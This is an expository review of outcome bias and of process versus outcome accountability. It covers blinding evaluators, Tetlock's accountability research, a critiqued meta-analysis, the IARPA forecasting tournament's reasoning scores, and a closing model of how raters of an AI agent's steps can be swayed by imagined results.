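When an evaluator can't otherwise tell good decisions from poor ones, blinding leads to 15 fewer correct verdicts per 100. Once the evaluator is more than two-thirds sure that a decision was good, a single failure is not enough evidence to reverse the verdict, so blinding loses no correct verdicts. If an evaluator is 90% sure but would follow the result anyway, blinding leads to 21 more correct verdicts per 100. Blinding is therefore most useful when the file on a decision is full and trustworthy, and hardest to justify when the file is thin.

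An evaluator can also rate the decision twice, first without knowing the result and again after learning it. In this example, someone who was 90% sure that a decision was good should drop to 82% after a failure. A drop to 33% would need an explanation, such as a fact that the result revealed. The blind rating makes the change visible, but it doesn't prevent bias in the second rating.

Evaluators who are blind to the result can still imagine one and rate the decision by it. Jurors in a bifurcated trial can guess that somebody was hurt. The students at the drawbridge planning meeting may have made the opposite guess, since Kamin and Rachlinski concede that people might treat a flood that has not happened as one that will not happen. If so, even the foresight group's 24% is not a neutral standard.

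## Answering for the process or for the result

The remedies described so far change what evaluators know or write down. An organisation can also tell decision makers in advance whether it will judge their reasoning or their results. This affects the decisions as well as the ratings, because people choose differently when they know how they will be judged. Early experiments suggested that people decide better when they have to answer for their reasoning, but later ones have made this much less certain.

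### What people answer for

Psychologists mostly use the definition of accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the early research. It says that people are accountable if they expect that they may have to justify to someone else what they think, feel or do. Sluga's doctoral thesis, *Hour of Judgment*, adds a broader sense in which people are accountable whenever someone evaluates their work and can reward or punish them, even if they never get to explain themselves.

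People held to process accountability expect others to judge how they reached a decision, while people held to outcome accountability expect others to judge the result, however they reached it. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) gives examples from schools and intelligence agencies. A school can judge teachers by their lesson plans and the clarity of their teaching, or by their pupils' test scores. An agency can judge analysts by how rigorously they weigh evidence, or by how often their forecasts come true.

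Most organisations combine process and outcome accountability. An investment firm, for example, might limit the risks its staff can take and reward them for the returns they earn within those limits. But a hybrid can lead people to concentrate on one goal and neglect the other, as team members tend to do when they are rewarded both for their own work and for the group's.

Supporters of process accountability argue that holding people responsible for things they can't control is unfair and wasteful, since it rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people who answer only for procedure will follow it as a ritual and then say they had no choice. They also argue that pressure for results makes people look for ways to control what had seemed uncontrollable.

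Whether people prefer process or outcome accountability depends partly on whom they distrust. In a 2013 study that Patil and colleagues describe, liberal American managers tended to want strict outcome accountability for company personnel officers, who must follow equal-opportunity law. Conservative managers tended to want it for public school teachers. When the managers heard that teachers had responded to outcome accountability by tampering with test scores, most liberals blamed the system and preferred to judge the process. Most conservatives thought the cheating showed that teachers needed stricter outcome accountability. The two groups swapped positions when personnel officers were the ones who cheated.

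Process accountability ranges from tight rules to open-ended justification. *Accountable for What*, a study of civil servants, compares people who answer for following specific rules, those held to looser standards, and those with no preset standard. A nurse who has to show a completed checklist and a physician who has to explain an unusual treatment are both accountable for their process, but only the physician has to work out what a good explanation would be.

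Patil and colleagues point out that laboratory experiments have nearly always used open-ended process accountability, in which participants don't know what the evaluator regards as good procedure. Organisations usually have rules that everyone knows. Evidence that people think better under open-ended accountability may therefore have little bearing on workplaces where they can satisfy the evaluator by following the rules.

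### When accountability improves thinking

Philip Tetlock's social contingency model of how people respond to accountability assumes that they want the approval of whoever will judge them and want to avoid unnecessary mental work. How they act on these motives depends on what they know about their audience and when they learn that they will have to answer to it.

If people know what the audience thinks, the easiest way to win its approval is to agree. If they don't, they have to prepare for objections from any direction, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. In one of his experiments, people took positions on controversial social issues. Those who knew the audience's views shifted towards them, while those who didn't considered more sides of the issue in the thoughts they wrote down privately.

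In another of Tetlock's experiments, accountability reduced the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence one sees first, but only among people who knew before they saw any evidence that they would have to justify their judgment. People who learn this only after committing to a decision tend to spend their effort defending it. A business simulation by Fox and Staw suggested that they are most likely to stick to a failing course when the audience is sceptical and their own job is insecure.

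Researchers who wanted to reduce a bias adopted two conditions from Lerner and Tetlock's review. Before showing people the evidence, they told them that they would be accountable to an audience, and they kept that audience's views hidden. Many also told people that they would have to explain how they had reached their judgment. Sluga lists studies that tried this approach on various biases, such as distorting new information to fit an option one already prefers, and concludes that most of them suggest that accountability can improve performance.

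These conditions are hard to meet at work, where people usually know what their boss thinks. According to *Do the Right Thing*, account managers and researchers in advertising agencies tend to favour their supervisors' quantitative style, while creative staff favour empathy and personal judgment. When both groups have to justify their responses, each may hold more firmly to its own way of deciding, which can make agreement harder without improving the decision.

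Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical and resistant to bias, and that most forms do not improve judgment. *Decision making and accountability*, an essay on charities and other social organisations, gives a more optimistic account, citing a review of five decades of experiments in which accountable people consistently searched for more relevant information, analysed it more and tried harder. Both accounts can be right, because people can put the extra effort into working out what their audience wants to hear.

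### Early evidence for judging the process

A sunk cost is money or effort that someone has already spent and can't recover. It shouldn't affect whether to continue with a project, but people often put more into a failing project because of what they have already spent. In 1992, Simonson and Staw found that people who had to answer for their process committed fewer additional resources to a failing course of action than people who had to answer for the outcome. A plausible reason is that people judged on their process can justify stopping by pointing to the bad news, while those judged on the outcome still need the project to succeed.

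The finding may not be reliable. Sluga notes that a later attempt to replicate it failed. The replication team ran two experiments, the first as close as possible to the original and the second with a larger sample and stronger accountability, and found no effect in either. Evidence for the tendency to persist is also mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered project, found partial support for Staw's 1976 study of how personal responsibility for a decision affects people's commitment to it.

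In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates reported that people who had to explain their methods made more accurate and better calibrated probability judgments, meaning that the things they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability causes more stress, because people can't fully control results, and that process accountability gives people more guidance.

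Neither explanation has much support. Sluga knew of only one study that had measured stress, and it found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. Open-ended process accountability also gives people hardly any guidance, since they learn only that they will have to explain themselves. There is better evidence for a third explanation, that people accountable for the process use information more thoroughly, though Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference in how much information people looked up.

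Some of the evidence for thoroughness comes from an eye-tracking experiment described in *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020). Eighty-three students played managers at a clothing retailer that had tried longer opening hours for a year. They studied performance figures from the trial and chose how much to invest in the project, from nothing to €100,000. The best amount, which they could work out from the figures, was €52,000. Half had to justify their choice in writing and expected to be judged on their reasoning. The other half expected to be judged only on how close they came to the best amount.

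About 33% of the process-accountable students chose the best amount, compared with 5% of the outcome-accountable students who had only the figures. The students were split into four groups, so the 5% was probably one student. About 30% of the outcome-accountable students who also had a diagram of how the company's measures influenced each other chose the best amount. The diagram did not help the process-accountable students. Outcome-accountable students may therefore have been motivated enough but unsure where to look.

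The figures determined the right answer, so luck did not affect how the experimenters judged these students. Most people who answer for results at work also answer for luck, as the physician in the bypass case would. The experiment can't show how people choose when they know that a sound decision may end badly and count against them.

Chance in an evaluation does not always reduce effort. Sluga describes work by Kareev and Avrahami on workers who compete for a bonus. If the employer monitors them less closely, a weaker worker has a better chance of winning by luck. Both workers then have more reason to try, the weaker one because winning is now a realistic possibility and the stronger one because winning is no longer assured.

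### Tasks where the advantage disappears

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) made an influential challenge to process accountability in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*. In three studies, people learned to predict something from several cues. In one version, they looked at pictures of phones designed for elderly people and used features such as colour and size to predict each phone's popularity. After each prediction they learned the phone's actual popularity, so they could improve with practice.

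De Langhe and colleagues compared two kinds of task. In an elemental task, each cue adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the other cues are. In a configural task, the effect of one cue depends on another. Invented popularity scores for four phones show the difference:

| Phone | Elemental task | Configural task |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, small | 10 | 10 |
| Red, small | 30 | 30 |
| Blue, large | 40 | 40 |
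| Red, large | 60 | 20 |

In the elemental task, red adds 20 points to any phone, so someone who knows the first three scores can work out the fourth. In the configural task, red adds 20 points to a small phone but takes 20 away from a large one, so nobody could infer the fourth score from the first three. People do better at configural tasks by remembering similar phones they have already seen.

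Process accountability improved judgment in the elemental tasks but not in the configural ones. De Langhe and colleagues argue that this is because having to justify a method helps people work out rules but doesn't improve their memory of past cases. The size of the benefit also depended on people's analytical intelligence and how much they relied on deliberate reasoning.

Later authors have sometimes made the result sound more balanced than it was. Patil and colleagues write that outcome accountability improved performance on configural tasks, but De Langhe and colleagues conclude only that the advantage of process accountability did not extend to those tasks. Sluga describes the two groups' accuracy on them as very similar.

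The gain in elemental tasks may be small as well. Sluga repeated that part of the study with students from the same pool of participants and found an effect about half as large, with much weaker statistical evidence. Process-accountable students seemed to know more about which features mattered, but their confidence was about as well calibrated as that of the outcome-accountable students, which doesn't fit what Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had found. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017), Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen used both kinds of task to test whether people who have to justify themselves switch from remembering cases to applying rules, and found no effect on strategy or accuracy.

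These experiments all left people free to choose their method. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) studied process accountability with a set standard, which is closer to how organisations work. Their participants predicted how well job applicants would do at a task. The task called for abstract thinking in one case and orderly procedures in another. According to Sluga, outcome accountability led to better performance when the standard was wrong for the task.

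That result fits the social contingency model, since people who know what the evaluator expects tend to supply it. If a hospital judges its staff on whether they follow a treatment protocol, the quality of their decisions will depend on the protocol, and any mistakes in it will spread. Outcome accountability gives staff a reason to depart from the protocol, but they may do so even when it is good. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a rule that the experimenters had given them. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage people to look for new strategies, but the finding doesn't show that people who rejected the rule had found a better one.

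Some good methods are also hard to defend. A rule of thumb that relies on one strong cue and ignores the rest can predict as well as a method that weighs everything, but looks careless when written down. Sluga found preliminary evidence that people accountable for outcomes adapt faster to tasks in which ignoring information helps. A similar concern applies to problems that people solve in a flash of insight. Eskenazi found that process accountability made people worse at one such type of problem, but compared them with people who were not accountable at all, so outcome accountability might have done the same harm.

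Having to give reasons can also cause mistakes. Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) found that people held accountable for their decision process could still show the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. People can easily justify choosing the better option by pointing out that it is superior to the decoy, even though this doesn't show how it compares with the remaining choice.

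Most of these comparisons have another problem. Patil and colleagues observe that experimenters have often treated the two groups differently in ways unrelated to process or outcome. Process-accountable participants typically expected an interview about how they had reached their decisions, which suggests that someone values their thinking. Outcome-accountable participants often had no chance to explain themselves and were simply paid for good results. Wording may matter too, since being asked to "justify" one's views sounds like an accusation rather than the curiosity conveyed by a request to help the evaluator understand. Some of the benefit credited to process accountability may come from being treated with respect.

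If so, the benefit could disappear when an employer uses process accountability because it doesn't trust its staff to choose sound methods. Patil and colleagues cite research in which close monitoring that signalled distrust made people less creative and less trustworthy.

### Nine experiments combined

In *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022) combined nine experiments from seven papers to find out whether task difficulty explains the conflicting results. They expressed each difference in performance as d. In the table, a positive d means that process-accountable people did better than outcome-accountable people.

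| Tasks | Experiments | Combined difference | Plausible range | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | −0.09 | −0.21 to 0.03 | 96% |
| Simple | 3 | 0.96 | 0.72 to 1.20 | 84% |
| Complex | 6 | −0.48 | −0.62 to −0.33 | 92% |

Overall, neither kind of accountability had a clear advantage. Process accountability worked much better for simple tasks, and outcome accountability worked moderately better for complex ones. Sharon and colleagues suggest that this is because examining one's own method uses some of a limited mental capacity. Simple tasks leave enough capacity for this, but complex tasks don't, so people do better on complex tasks if they concentrate on the result.

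Complexity is a reasonable explanation, but the numbers give it little support. I² estimates how much of the variation between experiments reflects real differences rather than chance. At 96%, the results vary so much that their average describes hardly any of the experiments. If complexity were the main reason, separating the simple experiments from the complex ones should have removed most of this variation, but I² was still 84% and 92% in the two groups.

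The plausible ranges are also too narrow. The margin of error given for all nine experiments together is ±0.12, about what a single experiment with the stated total of 1,080 people would have. The margin therefore doesn't seem to include the extra uncertainty from the experiments' contradictory results.

The details of the nine experiments raise more doubts:

| Task | People (outcome; process) | Complexity score | Classed as |
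|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | 207; 215 | 3 | complex |
| Predicting job applicants' performance at abstract work | 39; 40 | 2 | complex |
| Predicting job applicants' performance at orderly work | 39; 40 | 1 | simple |
| Judging job interviews | 80; 0 | 1 | simple |
| Generating ideas for a product | 37; 36 | 0 | simple |
| Negotiating a sales contract | 15; 15 | 2 | complex |
| Predicting the popularity of phones | 43; 44 | 3 | complex |
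| Computer simulation, first attempt | 44; 46 | 3 | complex |
| Computer simulation, second attempt | 207; 215 | 2 | complex |

Two reviewers scored each task from 0 to 3 on three aspects of complexity: how many actions it involves, how closely the actions have to fit together, and how much the person has to adapt to change. According to the paper's methods section, a task was simple if its mean score was 0 or 1 and complex if it was 2 or 3. But no task scored above 1 on any aspect, so by that rule all nine were simple. Sharon and colleagues seem to have used the total score instead, counting a task as complex if it scored 2 out of a possible 9.

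The two predictions about job applicants are almost the same task, but their scores differ by one point. Thinking of ideas for a new product scored 0, the lowest score, although inventing things is rarely routine. The experiment counted the ideas, which may be why the task seemed simple, but did not measure their quality. The simple group contains only three experiments, so reclassifying one could change the result considerably.

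The phone task is an even stranger case. De Langhe and colleagues designed their studies to compare simpler and more complex tasks, and found that process accountability did better in the simpler ones. Sharon and colleagues included only one phone experiment, classed it as complex and did not specify which kind of task it used. Comparing tasks within the same set of studies would have given better evidence about complexity than comparing negotiators with forecasters.

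The group sizes in the table add up to 1,362, not 1,080. One experiment has nobody in its process group, which would make a comparison impossible, and the second attempt at the computer simulation has the same group sizes as the forecasting tournament. These may be typing errors. If the second attempt had the same 44 and 46 people as the first, and the empty group had 50, the total would be 1,080.

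On those corrected figures, 422 of the 798 people in the complex group came from the forecasting tournament that Chang and colleagues ran in 2017, so the result for complex tasks depends heavily on one study. The two attempts at the simulation also seem to have measured the same people, which would make the evidence weaker than evidence from nine separate experiments.

Sharon and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses, including the small number of studies and the absence of healthcare workers among the participants. They also had to leave out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because that paper lacked the figures they needed. They still suggest that outcome accountability may suit nurses in intensive care, where work is complex and uncertain. That conclusion is risky because it rests on tasks such as forecasting and negotiating a sales contract. Patients in intensive care often die despite good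 nursing, so outcome accountability would hold nurses responsible for much that they cannot control.

### When the evaluator is accountable

Both the person who makes a decision and the person who judges it can be accountable. For example, a hospital might judge trainees on their reasoning while the supervisors who mark them answer to nobody. A finding about one person's accountability may not apply to the other's.

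Evaluators, too, can answer for their process or for their results. A supervisor with process accountability has to explain how they arrived at a mark, while one with outcome accountability has to show that the mark was right. To check whether it was right, the hospital needs something to compare it with. If the hospital uses what happened to the patient, it will reward supervisors for outcome bias, because they will do best by giving high marks whenever they expect a recovery.

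The clearest finding about accountable evaluators is that they tend to please their audience. Managers who have to explain performance ratings to the employees they rate often rate them too highly, because they know that every employee wants a high rating. In a review of accountability research, Hall (2015) traces the link between accountability and flawed evaluations to a 1990 study by Klimoski and Inks. Sluga suggests making managers also answer to a second audience with different preferences, such as a committee that compares ratings across departments. The same tendency could make reviewers harsher if they know that a hospital board wants someone to blame.

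Findings on auditors are more encouraging. Van Rinsum reports that process accountability has made them more accurate, more consistent and more sceptical. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment by Brtek and Motowidlo (2002), in which people judged job interviews, as evidence that process accountability makes judges more attentive. Neither auditing nor judging interviews requires evaluators to set aside a result they already know, so these benefits might not extend to reviews of past decisions.

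Gordon's survey found that telling people they would have to account for their performance did not reduce hindsight bias. In Tetlock's experiment on first impressions, accountability worked only if people knew about it before they saw the evidence. This may explain Gordon's finding, since someone reviewing an accident has usually heard how it ended before anyone asks for a justification.

Process accountability could increase the influence of a known result. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people who had to justify their process used irrelevant information more often. Sluga cites some evidence that process accountability can strengthen the dilution effect, in which useless details weaken the influence of useful ones, though other findings conflict with this. In the bypass case, a reviewer who wants to look thorough may feel obliged to discuss everything in the file, including the patient's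 death, which is irrelevant to the quality of the decision.

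## A forecasting tournament that scored reasoning apart from accuracy

Most experiments on accountability have lasted a single session and used tasks whose answers the experimenters already knew. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) instead describes a tournament in which 1,850 people forecast world events for ten months. This tournament supplied over half the people in the meta-analysis's complex group. The researchers judged some people on accuracy, some on reasoning and some on both. Other forecasters rated the reasoning while the question was still open, without seeing the probability it supported. The researchers could later compare these blind ratings with what happened.

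### Three ways of being judged

The experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015, during the last season of a competition sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015. They gave each possible answer a probability, could add a written justification, and could change the forecast until the question closed. They were an unusual group, since 94% had completed four years of higher education and 39% had taken part the season before. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams, but the effects of accountability did not clearly differ between the two groups.

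Everyone took a 90-minute online course in ten guidelines called CHAMPS KNOW. The C stands for comparison classes, sets of similar past events that show how often such events happen. Other guidelines cover updating a forecast, learning from past mistakes, and working out which leaders and institutions matter. At the end, people learned which randomly assigned standard Chang and colleagues would use to judge them.

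| Group | Judged on | Regular feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Quality of the forecasting process, whatever the accuracy | Process scores once a month, with examples of good justifications |
| Outcome | Accuracy, however reached | Accuracy scores whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month |
| Hybrid | Both, with equal weight | Both |

### Scoring one forecast

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible answer, one takes the difference between the forecast and the truth, counting the truth as 1 for the answer that proved right and 0 for the others. One then squares the differences and adds them up. Suppose someone gives answer A a 75% chance and answer B a 25% chance, and A happens:

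```
(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125
```

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Saying 50% on a question with two answers always scores 0.5. Giving 75% to the answer that turns out to be wrong scores 1.125, even if 75% was the right probability to give.

The Brier score on a single question therefore depends heavily on luck, but over many questions people get the best scores by reporting what they believe. The table shows three forecasts of an event whose true chance is 75%.

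| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.42 |

Chang and colleagues scored each person's current forecast every day and averaged the scores over all the days the question was open. A good forecast therefore counted for more if the person made it early than if they made it on the last day.

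### Building a score for the process

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it was based on forecasters' behaviour. Chang and colleagues searched data from the three previous seasons for habits that correlated with accuracy and chose four: how often people forecast on each question, how many web links they put in their justifications, how many news stories they opened on the site, and how many of their comments they marked as especially useful. Team scores included a few extra measures, such as the length of forum posts. Forecasters knew roughly how this half of the score worked, but not which habits counted.

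The other half came from trained forecasters who were not competing with the writers. They rated each justification from 1 to 5 on how useful it was for their own forecasts and how insightfully it applied the guidelines. Each justification received about 11 ratings on average. Chang and colleagues removed the writer's name and probability estimate, and adjusted for raters who were usually harsher or more lenient than others.

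In an example from the study's online appendix, a forecaster put the chance of an official no-fly zone over Syria before March 2015 at 15%, arguing that it would need either the Assad regime's cooperation or the destruction of Syria's air defences. Six days later, another forecaster read the argument, rated it 4 and lowered their own forecast from 30% to 15%. Nobody announced a no-fly zone, so the change improved the second forecaster's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.045.

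Much of the process score measured diligence, which is only part of good reasoning. Keen forecasters may open more news stories and also be more accurate, without the stories causing the accuracy. If so, judging people on how many stories they open could lead them to open more without improving their forecasts.

### Accuracy in the three groups

Chang and colleagues first averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages, so that each group counted as one crowd.

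| Group | Brier score of the average forecast |
|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 |
| Hybrid | 0.297 |
| Outcome | 0.277 |

Lower scores are better, and the process group did clearly worse than both others. On questions with two answers, a score of 0.277 is equivalent to giving the right answer a 63% chance every time, and 0.330 to about 59%. The difference between the outcome and process groups was small by the usual standards (d = 0.23).

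The outcome group's lead over the process group grew between the opening and closing of a question. It was also larger on questions that came late in the season, though this change was modest by the Brier score. Both changes were clearer when Chang and colleagues used the distance between forecast and result without squaring it.

Differences between individuals were less clear. Process-accountable people had slightly worse Brier scores than outcome-accountable people, but there was no reliable difference in the plain distance between their forecasts and the outcomes. The two groups did about equally well on early questions, and the outcome group did better on later ones by both measures. People in the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group throughout. The gap may be easier to see between crowds because averaging many forecasts cancels out much individual error.

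The individual differences look even smaller in a later analysis. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) included only people who had made at least ten forecasts in a season and written justifications of at least ten words. They measured accuracy in standard deviations, with higher figures for better forecasters. Their table labels one group only as "trained", which appears to be the outcome group.

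| Group | Accuracy, working alone | Accuracy, in teams | Words per justification, alone | Words per justification, in teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.00 | 0.18 | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Hybrid | 0.09 | 0.22 | 57.5 | 68.4 |
| Outcome | 0.01 | 0.21 | 45.9 | 53.6 |

Among these regular writers, accuracy differed much more between people who worked in teams and those who worked alone than between the kinds of accountability. But regular writers were a minority of those who started. For example, only 82 of the 207 process-accountable people who worked alone qualified, so the table can't show how accountability affected people who wrote little.

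### More persuasive, but no more helpful per update

The process group wrote longer justifications, and readers updated their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading one, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group's justifications and 8.2% for the outcome group's. Across all groups, 85% of the updates made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement per update was about the same whichever group the writer belonged to.

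If the 85% rate of helpful updates held for every group, 1,000 readings of process-accountable writers' work would produce about 90 helpful updates and 16 harmful ones, compared with about 70 and 12 for outcome-accountable writers' work. Chang and colleagues reasonably count this as a benefit of process accountability, because the process group's readers gained more in total. But those readers gained more because they updated more often, and each update was no better. Some of the updates would probably have improved the forecasts even without the justifications, since people were revising old forecasts when more was known.

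Readers also rated the process group 0.17 points higher on the five-point scale. According to the *Appendix*, this advantage fell to 0.01 after adjusting for comment length and the number of guidelines the writers said they had used. Readers could see a comment's length but not which guidelines its writer had ticked.

### Why the outcome group did better

Chang and colleagues had expected that standard practices might help at first but would later discourage people from experimenting. The growing gap fits that prediction, but it also fits less interesting explanations.

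The guidelines may not have been good enough. Chang and colleagues reply that training in them had improved accuracy in earlier seasons, and that people who reported using more of them were more accurate in all three groups. The second point is weak, because diligent people may both report using more guidelines and forecast better. These reports are also a poor record of what people wrote. Karvetski and colleagues used a computer model to detect comparison classes in the text, and its results correlated at only .29 with forecasters' own reports of using them.

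The training also made no clear difference to crowd accuracy in this season. Outcome-accountable forecasters scored 0.28 as a crowd if they had taken the course and 0.27 if they had not. If the guidelines added so little for people already trying to be accurate, judging other people by them was unlikely to add much.

The feedback was also uneven, since outcome-accountable people received a precise score about three times a month and could see how they ranked, while process-accountable people received a monthly score based on habits they could not identify. The reader ratings were new that season, so for the first three months people saw examples of highly rated justifications instead of their own ratings. The sample feedback letter for process-accountable forecasters even opens with the statement that they will be judged on "the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)". This looks like a copying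 error, since the rest of the letter describes the process score.

Frequent accuracy scores may have taught people more. The process group learned how each question turned out, but saw a breakdown of its Brier scores only after the season ended. Members of the hybrid group answered for their process and also received accuracy scores, and individually they did as well as the outcome group, so answering for one's process doesn't seem to have done much harm by itself. A fairer test would give process-accountable people the same accuracy scores as everyone else, while still judging them only on their reasoning. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that critics could call their version of process accountability unfairly weak, and that they had only one chance to design it.

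The tournament was also a good place to learn from results because it had over 130 questions with clear answers, and every forecast was a number that the researchers could score. People in the outcome group were therefore accountable for their average score across many forecasts, unlike the physician in the bypass case, who would be accountable for the outcome of a single patient.

More people also dropped out of the process group. Among those working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group. This could have distorted the comparison in either direction, depending on who left.

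The claim that any accountability is better than none has the weakest support. A group with no accountability scored 0.41 as a crowd, against 0.28 for an outcome-accountability group that looked comparable (lower scores are better). Chang and colleagues conclude that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did. But the group with no accountability had also received no training or feedback. The paper describes random assignment in one passage but later states that these people "were not randomly assigned to the control condition" and were not well matched, so they could have been worse forecasters from the start.

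### What accurate forecasters write

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) compared the written justifications of the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters on a public website. The most accurate forecasters wrote more, expressed more uncertainty, cited outside sources more often and paid more attention to past events. Using only the text, a computer model correctly identified a forecaster's group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

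Karvetski and colleagues (2022) tested more specific ideas on four seasons of the IARPA tournament. One example was a question about whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range in the summer of 2019. One forecaster speculated about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017. Comparing an event with similar past events, as the second forecaster did, provides a starting point for estimating a probability. People who used such comparisons more often were more accurate (r = .32), as were people who weighed opposing arguments against each other (r = .28). Tentative language, which good forecasters had used more in Zong and colleagues' data, was unrelated to accuracy in this tournament.

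These are averages over each person's many justifications. They do not show that writing this way makes anyone more accurate, and a forecaster may settle on a number first and think of reasons afterwards.

### Whether readers can recognise good reasoning

According to the *Appendix*, people whose comments received higher ratings from readers tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of .27.

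The ratings were much worse at showing which comments would help. Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, studied comments from the same tournament. Comments with higher ratings were more likely to make readers change their forecasts (r = .45), but the ratings were unrelated to whether those changes improved accuracy (r = .01). Many comments prompted only one update, so the measure of improvement was noisy and could have hidden a weak relationship. But a computer model trained on the comments' wording predicted improvement to some extent (r = .21), so the wording contained information that the ratings did not reflect. Helpful comments used more words such as "though" and "whereas", while readers favoured quotations, numbers and references to news articles.

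In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a sample of the tournament's ratings (58,104 ratings of 5,190 justifications) with the writers' own accuracy. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, score each justification for 60 patterns, such as statistical reasoning and oversimplification. They combined the pattern scores into one, using the weights that had best predicted accuracy in the three earlier seasons.

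| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters, averaged over at least ten justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings | .07 | .40 |
| Language model's combined score | .23 | .50 |

The .07 correlation is low partly because luck affects the accuracy of any one forecast. Even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated at only about .13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. Luck matters less over many forecasts, which helps explain why average ratings identified good forecasters so much better. The difference between .40 and .50 could be due to chance, because only 141 people had enough rated justifications.

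But luck can't explain which justifications readers rated highly. Length correlated at .62 with their ratings and at −.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. Readers also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest predictor of an inaccurate forecast after controlling for the other patterns. Agreement between readers averaged .24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Collecting about 11 ratings per justification reduces the effect of this disagreement, but it can't remove a preference for length that most readers share.

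The comparison with the language model was not quite fair to the readers. They were given only the justification, while the model was also given the probability. In the full set of forecasts, one of the best signs of accuracy was whether the probability and the justification agreed, which the readers had no way to judge. The model's score also used weights learned from thousands of past results, and the readers had no comparable training in which features of a justification predict accuracy.

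Readers did better in a newer study with different forecasters and questions that closed in the summer of 2025. They rated how helpful each justification was for updating their own forecasts, and Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with accuracy for 42,809 justifications. For single forecasts, the readers' ratings had a correlation of .19 with accuracy, slightly higher than the language model's .16. For forecasters, the model's correlation was higher, at .46 compared with the readers' .33. Length was again the feature most closely related to the readers' ratings.

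In the original tournament, the ratings were most useful for spotting weak work. Among the lowest-rated third of justifications, higher ratings went with more accurate forecasts. Within the middle and top thirds, ratings had no clear relationship to accuracy.

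## Rating a step by the result one imagines

The tournament's readers did not know the results when they rated an argument, but they could still guess how its question would turn out. Someone who rates an AI agent's step halfway through a task is in the same position. Their score may reflect the step itself, their forecast of where it leads, or a mixture of both.

### When a forecast belongs in the rating

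A rater is right to ask what a step is likely to lead to, because no one can judge a risky choice, such as the bypass operation, without considering its possible results.

Unlike a known result, a forecast gives the rater no information that the decision maker lacked. A rater who makes a forecast from the same file as the decision maker has only worked out what the file implies. Baron and Hershey remark that a result by itself can't improve the decision that led to it "unless the decision maker is clairvoyant". There is even less reason to count an imagined result, since it may never happen.

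Forecasts can still distort a rating. The rater may get the odds wrong, or may know the odds but imagine only one outcome. A rater can also use the odds correctly to decide that a step was sound, then mark it down anyway because the prospects are poor.

### A simple model

The following formula is an illustration, not a finding:

```
rating = (1 − w) × soundness + w × Σ p(o) u(o)
```

Soundness is the step's decision quality. Each o is a possible result, p(o) is the probability the rater gives it, and u(o) is its value. The sum starting at Σ is the step's expected value under the rater's forecast. The weight w runs from 0, for a rater who scores only soundness, to 1, for a rater who scores only the forecast.

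Suppose an agent is trying to fix a faulty program. It can run a search that has a 40% chance of finding the cause, which is worth 100 points, and otherwise finds nothing. Or it can apply a patch that will certainly remove some of the symptoms, which is worth 30 points. The search has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 points, so it is the better step. If a step's soundness is its expected value at the correct odds, the search has a soundness of 40 and the patch has a soundness of 30.

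A rater who forecasts correctly also gets 40 for the search and 30 for the patch from the second half of the formula, so the ratings are the same whatever the value of w. But a rater who pictures only the most likely result imagines the search finding nothing, so for that rater the second half gives 0 for the search and 30 for the patch.

| Weight on the forecast (w) | Rating of the search | Rating of the patch | Preferred step |
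|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | search |
| 0.25 | 30 | 30 | neither |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | patch |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | patch |

The better step gets the lower rating once the imagined result counts for more than a quarter of the rating. In general, the rating is off by w times the gap between the forecast and the step's soundness, where w is the weight given to the imagined result. The error is therefore small if the forecast has little weight or is close to the step's soundness.

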